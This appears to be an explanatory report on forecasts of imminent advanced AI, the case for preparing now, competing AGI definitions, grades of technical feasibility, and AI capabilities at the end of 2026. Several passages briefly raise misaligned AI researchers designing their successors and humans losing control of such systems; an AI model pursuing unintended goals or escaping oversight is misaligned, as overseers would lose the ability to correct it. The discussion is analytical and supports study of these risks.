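# Feasible and speculative AI: forecasts of imminent advanced AI and the case for preparing

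## The argument that imminent AI calls for preparation now

Researchers, company executives and politicians now publicly predict that computer systems will be able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do within a few years. Many of them conclude that governments, companies and scientists should prepare now. Some critics think the predicted dates are far too early. Others agree that very capable systems are coming soon but doubt that society will change as quickly, and some ethicists object in principle to planning around technology that nobody has built.

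The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, argued in a post on 10 November 2026 that advanced AI is imminent and calls for action now. The post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), predicted that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027, based largely on a new estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research. It also called it "incredibly urgent" to pause, or at least slow, the development of the most capable models. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), which several of the same people had helped write nineteen months earlier, was more reserved. It told a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive, but stated that it aimed at predictive accuracy and was "not a recommendation or exhortation".

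The group's forecast dates had shifted in between. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. In August, even the author with the earliest dates gave only a 50% chance that AI would take over AI research before 2029. So the wish for a slowdown came before the 2027 forecast, and the forecast made that wish urgent.

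A date alone does not get anyone to a pause, though. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers can build the system in question.
2. It may arrive by a given date.
3. Its effects would be large, and could be good or bad.
4. Useful preparation takes longer than the warning that people would get.
5. The proposed measure would help, and is worth its cost.

Therefore people should act now.

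Whether anyone can build such a system is a question for science and engineering. The evidence is what present systems do, how fast they improve, and whether anybody knows of an obstacle that more work would not remove. Believers and sceptics disagree less here than one might expect. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defends a sceptical position on imminent superintelligence, yet declines to assume that human abilities rest on some mysterious mechanism that machines could never replicate. (The concession is a cheap one, since a thing can be possible in principle and three hundred years away.)

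Trends in measured performance and forecasters' track records both bear on when advanced AI will arrive. But the premise is only that it may arrive soon, so the argument can succeed even if the forecast date is less likely than not. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI takes over AI research in 2027 below 50%, contrary to the AI Futures Project, and still concludes that the world needs more time. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares the situation to that of a town beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. He argues that the mayor cannot carry on as usual merely because the experts also find it credible that nothing will happen. How high the probability has to be depends on how burdensome the proposed measure is, so whether a given probability is high enough can be judged only for a specific measure.

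Judging whether the effects of advanced AI would be large, and whether they would be good or bad, requires evidence from economics, the history of earlier technologies, and tests of whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended. Capability scores cannot settle either question. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align an AI researcher (to make it reliably pursue the intended goals), and that letting a misaligned one design its successors would leave everyone in an extremely bad position. Their call for a pause depends heavily on that claim. The trend lines in their post concern the speed of AI research and are not evidence for or against it.

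The evidence about warning and preparation concerns lead time, the time from the decision to prepare until the preparation works. In the Forethought essay, Ord lists slow but valuable projects, including founding a research field, completing a doctorate and rising through a large organisation or a government. A book needs about five years from first plan to real effect, and Ord gives roughly a one in five chance that AI that transforms the world will arrive within five years. Ord does not expect the uncertainty to clear up in time, because by the time everyone agrees, only knee-jerk responses will be left.

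One could object that some measures can be taken quickly. A government that already had the legal powers and inspectors could order a halt within days, so it would lose little by waiting, although acquiring those powers and inspectors is slow. Other measures may be too slow to help. If AI takes over AI research next summer, a five-year project that starts today will finish long after that. The argument therefore supports starting a particular preparation now only if advanced AI arrives late enough for the measure to take effect, but early enough that delay would use up time needed to prepare.

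Like any policy, a measure to prepare for advanced AI needs evidence about whether it would work and what it would displace. A pause in AI development gives up whatever the delayed systems would have discovered or earned during that time. Training more students in AI safety sacrifices very little by comparison, so a much weaker forecast can justify it. Mowshowitz considers either kind of plan bad if it needs more time than an early arrival of advanced AI would leave, or if it has no fallback in case 2027 passes without incident.

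A pause would also remove the clearest test of the AI Futures Project's prediction for 2027, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If companies paused and no AI system able to work as a researcher appeared that year, the outcome would neither confirm nor refute the forecast.

### The systems in question

Nearly all of these forecasts concern systems developed from the language model, a program that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called weights, and training is the process of finding good ones. Developers feed the model a vast amount of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. Later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer or that solve a problem correctly. The weights usually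 stay fixed after training, so a conversation with the model does not change them.

In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, George Musser reports an argument from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that predicting words can produce something like intelligence because it requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. To continue the text "17 times 24 equals", for example, a model has to multiply, or do something that works just as well. On this view, a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, including many it was not directly trained for.

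Training and running models takes large numbers of specialised chips. Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of calculation those chips can do, and it limits how large a model a company can train and how many copies it can run at once. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers release models with open weights, which anyone can download. A developer cannot recall weights once they have been published or stolen. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training an automated AI researcher, and maybe its weights.

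An agent is a model that carries out a task with many steps under little supervision. The model writes an instruction such as "open this file" or "run this program". Software around the model, often called a harness, executes the instruction and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests agents by placing them in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. The agents have to explore, work out how things behave, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. The model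 scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next.

Press reports then set the 99.9% beside the 7.8% of another OpenAI model, Sol, which had used the standard harness. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the outlet corrected its own coverage on this point: the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, still an enormous jump. A benchmark score, in other words, belongs to a model together with its harness. (The benchmark did not last long in any case. By 17 November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%.)

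### The milestones

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, and the best timelines give a probability for each date. People who compare timelines first have to check whether the milestones are the same, and the most popular milestone is the vaguest.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Musser recounts that before companies adopted the term, a small group of researchers used it for their then unfashionable goal of building thinking machines. They meant generality, which is distinct from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, and the first large language models were general despite being barely articulate.

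Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind built this distinction into a grid called Levels of AGI, which classifies systems by breadth and performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out the thresholds. Above the lowest level, "Emerging", a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts as a narrow virtuoso, and the systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI". In the version of the grid reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), "general" means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

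Placing a model on the grid is hard because it requires testing both the model and a sample of skilled adults on most of the things that skilled adults do. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), found that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

People define transformative AI by its effects, whatever the design of the system. Ord's working definition, in the Forethought essay, is AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This definition helps planners because most preparations have to yield their benefits before the world changes dramatically, so the date of that change is the one that matters, whether or not the system counts as AGI.

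The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also uses two more specific milestones. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so the group says it could automate all white-collar work.

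These milestones are connected by recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. A SAR could be quite limited outside its own field and still lead to TED-AI and superintelligence by improving its successors. Mowshowitz concedes that self-improvement has no exact starting moment, but it can still make sense to say that it has clearly begun once humans are less and less involved and progress keeps accelerating. Mowshowitz also lists other events that people may mean when they discuss timelines, including the first large impact on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could happen years apart.

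Forecasts of advanced AI depend partly on the milestone chosen. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, whereas Ord gives a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. They differ partly because they disagree and partly because Ord wrote before the November evidence. But Ord's milestone also requires science and technology to move at double speed, which could happen some time after TED-AI first exists in a data centre.

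### One model, two verdicts

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no generally accepted test exists. Checking the claim against possible definitions is instructive.

The first standard is one that Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego proposed in *Nature* in February 2026. They reason that a general intelligence need not know everything or be able to do every task, because no individual person does. Erika Johnson, in the university's account of their essay, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in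 olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve and the scholars do not require. They concluded that the leading language models of the time had already passed the lower two tiers and were AGI. Astra, which came out seven months after the essay, also meets this standard. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, according to figures that AGI Society collected.

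*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. This sounds no more demanding than the previous definition, but the paper measures it differently. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results, to divide cognition into ten domains, each worth 10%. Only a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 of 10 points for reasoning about new problems, and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Its total was 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4.

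Astra almost certainly fails this definition, though it has no official total because Hendrycks and colleagues chart only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project's website. A model with perfect marks in the other nine domains and a zero for memory storage would total only 90%. The memory storage tests include recalling a story after a delay and sticking to a user's corrections over time without a reminder, which is hard for a system whose weights do not change. Musser, writing about Astra's release, still counted learning among the weaknesses of current models. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are loose evidence of the same weakness, since the model did far better when outside software preserved its reasoning.

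The two verdicts on Astra differ over whether general intelligence includes lasting learning, so no further experiment on it would reconcile them. Chen and colleagues think that industry leaders who demand instant learning ask for more than people ask of one another. But Hendrycks and colleagues test something closer to remembering yesterday, and a person who could not do that would struggle in most jobs, however brilliant in conversation. People concerned about employment therefore have good reason to care about the missing domain, though it may matter less to those worried about automated AI research, provided that a harness can keep adequate notes.

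Verdicts vary further under other definitions. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived. The AGI pioneer Joscha Bach, by contrast, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet, which rules out every large language model because of how it is built. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) left open whether Astra meets that definition, since OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. Even a definition that looks exact can leave gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether showing an ability only when prompted is enough.

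Ord also thinks it debatable whether AGI is already here, but he does not conclude that the term is useless. In the Forethought essay, he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning their route from the valley can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud and pack rope for the poor visibility. Once they are in the mist, it is much less useful to argue about exactly where it began. By that reasoning, AGI was a good enough term for planning in 2015 but is a poor one in 2026, when planners do better to name the specific ability or effect that calls for a response.

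### Three claims about speed

People who expect superintelligence soon usually hold several beliefs together, and opponents often reject them as a group. Williams separates three of these beliefs, each combining a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go.

| Claim | Direction | Speed and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent self-improvement | AI does more and more of the work of building AI | Most of that work within a few years, with a dramatic acceleration of progress |
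| Imminent superintelligence | AI overtakes people at more and more cognitive tasks | Soon afterwards, far beyond the most capable people at virtually all of them |
| Imminent transformation | AI changes how people live and work | Radically and almost at once, perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade |

Each of these claims could be true without the next one being true. AI might do most AI research by 2028 while its successors improve only gradually, because experiments still take time and chips. The AI Futures Project's forecasts already allow for some delay at this stage. Its forecasters all think a SAR is likely in 2027, but some of them give TED-AI well under a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. Superintelligence might also exist for years before most workplaces changed much. Electricity took decades to alter daily life, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and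 Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similarly gradual pace.

Williams agrees with enthusiasts about the direction of AI development, but thinks that self-improvement will probably be slower than they expect, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and social change more gradual. Williams knows of no decisive sceptical argument, and holds that the strongest ones do not dispute the direction.

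Someone who accepts the direction of the forecasts but not their speed already grants most of what the argument for preparation requires about feasibility, and much of what it requires about large effects. Speed affects the date and the amount of warning, so it mainly determines which preparations make sense. If change takes twenty years, there is time to found research fields, train officials and rewrite laws, and an emergency pause in 2026 looks premature. If a SAR arrives in 2027, a doctorate that starts now will come too late to influence it, and the only measures left are those that work within months or give slower measures more time.

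Williams goes further and argues that, because the believers might be right, the possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. How heavily is still an open question, because "might be right" could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance. A government could reasonably fund research and demand more openness from AI companies at 2%, but want a probability closer to 40% before agreeing to halt an industry.

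## Degrees of feasibility, from deployed to merely conceivable

"Might" can leave unclear both how likely something is and in what sense it is possible. It can describe a machine that works but costs too much, or one that would merely break no known law of physics. Two people can argue about a forecast before they notice that one is talking about what engineers could build and the other about what is logically possible.

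AI systems fall into five grades of feasibility. Each grade has a test that does not require guessing when a system will be built, and a system belongs in the highest grade whose test it passes.

| Grade | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In general use | Ordinary customers can get the system and rely on it for the task, with nobody from the developer standing by | Machine translation of a letter |
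| Demonstrated | A system has done the whole task, but it fails too often or costs too much for ordinary use | Landing people on the Moon |
| Reachable by extension | Specialists can write a plan in which every step is more of something that has already worked | An agent that handles slightly longer tasks than today's |
| Awaiting a discovery | Every plan has a step that nobody knows how to carry out, but specialists can name what is missing | Reading a person's detailed thoughts from a brain scan |
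| Merely conceivable | The idea contains no contradiction and breaks no known law of nature, but nobody can say what they would have to find out | Time travel |

Anything that fails even the last test is impossible. In *(Im)Plausibility2*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann gives the examples of a circle with corners, which contradicts itself, and a perpetual-motion machine, which breaks the laws of nature. Time travel and a mountain of gold the size of Manhattan do neither, but human ability and the state of the planet still rule them out.

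Two more rules stop people from grading too generously. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) apply both in *RAIL* when rating AI projects from written descriptions. They judge a project at its claimed scope, so success at folding towels does not show that a robot can do all the housework. They also rate a system with several essential parts by the weakest one.

The hardest distinction to make is between plans that only extend existing methods and plans that need a new discovery, because people have to judge before anyone has tried the plan. Seth Lazar's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives an example. In mid-2022 many people thought that true competence in language would require AGI. Even once language models had it, one could plausibly argue that their design limited them. A model used the same amount of computation for every word, however hard the problem, and each word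 committed it further to the approach it had taken. Developers then trained models to reason at length before answering, which let them use more computation on hard problems and abandon approaches that weren't working. In hindsight this looks like an extension, since it meant more training of the same kind of model, but a sceptic in 2022 could reasonably have called it a missing discovery. It is just as easy to mistake a missing discovery for an extension, so a plan for extending existing methods ought to specify which result would show that it had failed.

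Feasibility in this sense concerns what people could build, which is a separate question from whether or when they will. Engineers began boring a tunnel under the English Channel in the early 1880s, but the British government stopped them for fear of invasion, and the first trains did not run through a tunnel until 1994. For much of that time the obstacle was political. Other feasible things never happen. Nordmann mentions breeding people solely to harvest their organs, which is biologically possible but which nobody should want.

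Nordmann would not call that feasible, because he requires a feasible technology to be legal, affordable and socially acceptable. He expects objections to this, and a narrower sense that leaves out those requirements is more useful for an argument about preparation. Under his definition, a ban on an AI system would make that system infeasible, and a government might conclude that it no longer needed inspectors.

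An AI system can work before an institution is ready to deploy it. A hospital may own a diagnostic model that works well but be unable to use it because it has no agreement to share patient data and no staff to check the results. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) proposes judging an institution's readiness for a particular AI system separately from the system's technical maturity.

### Technology readiness levels

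Engineers already have a well-known scale for technical maturity. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived it in 1974 with seven levels, and the agency adopted nine in the 1990s. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines each level. At level 1, somebody has observed and reported basic principles, and a peer-reviewed publication is enough evidence. At level 2, an inventor has identified an application but has no proof that it works. Level 3 requires a proof of concept for the critical function. Engineers test components in the laboratory at level 4 and in realistic conditions at level 5. Levels 6 and 7 are for prototypes, and by level 7 the prototype has to work in its actual environment on the ground, in the air or in space. The finished product has passed its tests at level 8 and completed a real mission at level 9.

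Readiness levels suit a heat shield, which has one job that its designers know in advance, better than a general-purpose AI model, which has no single job. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *AI Watch*, plotted the readiness of AI technologies against their generality and found that the higher levels were achievable for technologies with narrow abilities. A readiness level therefore means little unless the scope is specified. The same language model could be at level 9 for translating hotel reviews and at level 4 for keeping a company's accounts unsupervised, and averaging the two would not help an accountant decide whether to use it.

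NASA's levels also require the inventor to name an application at level 2 and direct all later work towards it. Developers of a language model, by contrast, train it first and learn much of what it can do afterwards, partly from users who try things nobody had planned. People can therefore discover an ability in a product that millions already have. Level 8 requires developers to demonstrate "all functionality" in simulated operation, but nobody can list all the functions of a model that will attempt almost any request.

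Ratings can also fall. Vasquez and colleagues point out that an AI system that passed its laboratory tests may perform worse once deployed, because the data it receives in use differ from the test data. Lavin and colleagues' machine-learning version of the scale allows projects to move back down. Other revisions add conditions on data, governance and human readiness, which can also change a rating. In case studies by Browne and colleagues, commercially mature systems at level 9 dropped as low as level 1.

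Technology readiness scales don't help much with forecasts of advanced AI. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which proposes a revised framework for military AI, explicitly excludes artificial general intelligence as speculative. NASA's scale barely distinguishes between technologies at the earliest stages. A plan that needs only more computing power, one that still needs a discovery, and a daydream can all sit at or below level 2. Much of the argument about imminent AI is over which of these three it is.

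### Possible, plausible and probable

Scholars who study the future describe this lower end in terms of probability, possibility and plausibility, but they use the words loosely. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, complained that practitioners often treat the three as interchangeable.

"Possible" is the easiest term to define. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2016) calls a development possible if it is consistent with current knowledge. He calls the possibility verified if researchers have shown that consistency, which is a much stronger position than nobody having shown an inconsistency. It is a mistake to treat unverified possibilities as impossible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2001, when it based its range for future sea-level rise exclusively on climate models that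 did not represent the melting of the polar ice sheets. The range therefore left out higher rises that nobody had ruled out. Someone who argues that language models will never do original research, because nobody has shown how they could, makes the same mistake.

Believers can make the corresponding mistake of treating whatever is possible as achievable. Betz notes that our galaxy may contain an even number of sun-like stars, but nobody can bring that about. Betz mainly criticises a 2011 scenario by the conservation group WWF in which the world runs entirely on renewable energy by 2050. WWF called this achievable, but the scenario relied on many favourable assumptions that policymakers may be unable to make true. Likewise, a detailed story in which a company builds a safe superintelligence shows at most that this outcome is consistent with what we know.

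"Plausible" is harder to define. Nordmann calls a scenario plausible if it is feasible and easy enough to imagine that we should not be terribly surprised if it happened. Horse-drawn public buses are feasible, since cities once had them, but they are not plausible today. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) instead requires enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable", and *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019) found no consensus on what the word means. Nordmann calls a scenario probable if people can assign it a probability and that probability is high enough to make it likely.

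On this account plausibility works as a filter, since people estimate probabilities only for scenarios they already take seriously. Nordmann and Betz both discuss the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that swallows the Earth. Nordmann calls the idea simply implausible and says that it has not proven worthy of sustained discussion. Betz presumes that the collider is safe, but cites safety studies from 2003 and 2008 that did discuss the idea and adds that they could refute only the mechanisms somebody had thought of. Betz's position is stronger, because a filter that depends on what surprises us will discard some scenarios just because they are unfamiliar. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, argues that plausibility, like probability, ties thinking to past outcomes and known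 possibilities.

Nordmann is more persuasive about forecasts that depend on other forecasts. To say what superintelligence would do to the economy, one has to judge whether a world with superintelligence will follow from ours, and then what would be plausible in that world. Nordmann calls this "plausibility squared" and holds that no method of foresight can settle such claims unless somebody first reduces them to claims about trends already under way. This requirement is close to the test for extension, and it is demanding. Someone forecasting automated AI research can at least try to meet it by citing present trends, but someone forecasting what AI systems several generations after those automated researchers will invent can't.

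### Arguments from mere possibility

Some arguments do not depend on a trend. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) defines a mere possibility argument as one that draws a conclusion from the mere possibility that a course of action will have certain consequences. In the negative version, A can lead to B and B should not happen, so nobody should do A. In the positive version, A should be done because it can lead to B and B would be good.

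Arguments from mere possibility are sometimes sound. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol and is about to fire it at his own head for fun, "it can be loaded" is reason enough to stop, even with no evidence that it is loaded, because he loses nothing by putting it down. But people can produce such arguments without limit, because almost any action could in principle start a chain of events that ends in war.

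Hansson, who was writing about nanotechnology, proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects is whether the same action could have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. For example, AI might help attackers shut down an electricity grid, but it might also help defenders find the weak points first. Unless there is a reason to think one effect is more likely or larger, the mere possibilities cancel out. The test of alternative causes is whether the feared result could happen just as easily without the action. Hansson uses it against the worry that nanotechnology will divide rich from poor, since any useful new technology might do the same, and the reply works equally well for AI.

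The fear that people will lose control of AI systems that design their own successors does better on the test of alternative causes, because it is hard to see how that disaster could happen without AI. It does less well on the test of alternative effects, because a proponent of faster development can answer that the same systems might prevent a pandemic that would kill as many people. The two sides then need evidence about which outcome is more likely. In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, Hansson (2011) adds criteria for how seriously to take an argument that passes these tests: how novel the danger is, whether it lacks limits in space and time, and whether it interferes with complex systems. Loss of control would score high on all three.

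Both tests are for cases where nobody has useful probabilities. Someone who cites measured trends to support a 20% chance of transformative AI is making a different kind of argument, and a critic has to dispute the trends. When a system is merely conceivable, there is usually only its possibility to argue about.

### Five hard cases

The distinction between extending current methods and needing a new discovery matters most for the automated AI researcher. AI that writes code is in general use, so the grade of a full replacement for human researchers (the AI Futures Project's SAR) depends on skills where AI is weaker, such as choosing which experiments to run and learning from months of failed ones. People who expect a SAR in 2027 generally think developers can train these skills too, with a harness to keep notes. A sceptic can reply that it takes months to see whether research judgement was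 good, so developers have little to reward in training, and that notes are a poor substitute for lasting learning. On that view, a SAR requires a new discovery. The dispute is testable, because the sceptic's case would become much weaker if agents with good notes could carry a long research project to a useful result without help.

The feasibility of a household robot that can do *any* chore is harder to grade than that of one that can do many. Robot vacuum cleaners are in general use, and several companies have shown robots folding laundry. Optimists think more training data and cheaper parts will extend these abilities to the remaining chores. Pessimists point to the difficulty of giving robots a sense of touch, the variety of kitchens that developers have never seen, and the need for greater reliability than office software requires, since a robot that drops one glass in fifty is worse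 than no robot. The two sides may also disagree about the word "any", as many pessimists would rate the robot more feasible if it didn't have to do chores like cleaning the gutters.

The tests are hard to apply to conscious AI, meaning AI that has experiences of its own, because they all assume that people would recognise success. Someone who thinks the right kind of information processing is sufficient for consciousness has to accept that a system in general use may already be conscious without anybody knowing. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue will say that no digital computer can have it, which puts conscious AI below the bottom grade. Someone who thinks we lack the theory needed to decide may grade it as awaiting a discovery. All three may agree completely about what present models can do, and further engineering may not change any of their views.

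Whole-brain emulation means copying a particular brain into a computer in enough detail that the simulation behaves as the brain would. Researchers have mapped the wiring of some small animals' brains, but a wiring diagram does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience, and nobody knows how much of that detail an emulation would need. Human emulation therefore seems better graded as "awaiting a discovery" than as an enormous extension of the mapping done so far. Somebody could make that discovery next year, perhaps with AI doing much of the work, so the grade does not imply that emulation is far off.

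A company that has built a model but not released it can grade the model as demonstrated, and its staff may already rely on it every day. Outsiders have only the company's word, and the company may have reasons to exaggerate the model's abilities or to keep quiet about them. A cautious outsider might therefore grade the same model as merely reachable by extension, which would underrate the model but fit the evidence available to outsiders. That evidence can also change suddenly. Lazar, whose "technological horizon" covers roughly the top three grades, notes that companies can deploy a new model to billions of people through a software update alone. A government that waits for a public demonstration before it prepares may find that the model is released the same day.

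## What AI systems can and cannot do at the end of 2026

The best AI systems of late 2026 can help prove a theorem that had gone unproved for more than 160 years. But without human help, they finish fewer than half of the research tasks OpenAI's staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. Each ability therefore needs its own feasibility grade.

### In general use

Chat assistants are the clearest case. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, and they draft letters, translate menus and summarise documents without supervision from OpenAI staff. The grade covers only tasks where the user can spot an error or live with one, which excludes unsupervised legal advice, even though the assistants readily give it.

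Coding agents are also in general use. Staff at an AI company are not typical users, but their habits show how far people now rely on these agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) describes teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

Driverless taxis are in general use on the streets of some cities. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November. That month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The same car therefore gets one grade for driving passengers around a city and a different grade for driving them anywhere a human would.

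### Demonstrated, but not yet dependable

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge has described guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The result shows that a mathematician and a model can settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but one success doesn't establish how likely Claude is to produce a proof for another.

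Protein design does have a success rate. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI showed that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs attached to their intended targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Whether 11% is good depends on what a failure costs. A laboratory that makes twenty designs has about a 90% chance of at least one that binds, if the successes are independent of each other, and it can throw the rest away. (A protein that binds is still a long way from a medicine.)

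Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has outperformed generalist physicians on simulated cases, but its ability to diagnose real patients is harder to judge. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in which the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through these cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Each simulated case had a right answer, and the information was available to whoever asked for it. The study did not test how the system handles delayed test results or patients who forget to mention a symptom.

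### How quickly abilities change grade

Several tests designed to remain difficult for AI have done so for little more than a year. One is Tier 4, the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. The best score at launch was about 5%, but Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated after GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge and reasoning in many disciplines, the best model in the original paper by Phan and colleagues scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2.

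Something similar happened with AI models' ability to find errors in research papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured recall, the share of errors that models found, in papers that evaluate public policies.

| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) |
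| Finding errors in policy papers | About 30% (early 2025) | 99% (July 2026) |

Part of the rise on Humanity's Last Exam came from letting models use tools. *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (McKenna, 2025) reported that a product that could search the web and run programs reached 26% within weeks of the test's publication. The 99% recall comes from papers with a single error to find, and it doesn't show how many false alarms the model raised. Still, anyone who said in early 2025 that such scores would require a new discovery was proved wrong within two years, which is a reason to be wary of confident claims that some other ability requires one.

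The three tests all used questions with known answers, and scores have been much lower on problems without them. In December 2025 OpenAI released FrontierScience, a two-part set of science problems. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* reported that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style questions but 25% on open-ended research tasks. GPT-5.2 is now an old model, but measurements of newer agents at work show that the gap persists.

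### OpenAI's measurements of its own research agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) is the most detailed public account of what agents achieve in ordinary use at a leading AI company. It covers tasks that OpenAI's researchers actually wanted done. OpenAI sorted these tasks by how long a person would need and estimated how often agents completed them without human intervention.

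Between March and October, coding agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate also varied by kind of work. From August to mid-October, it was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

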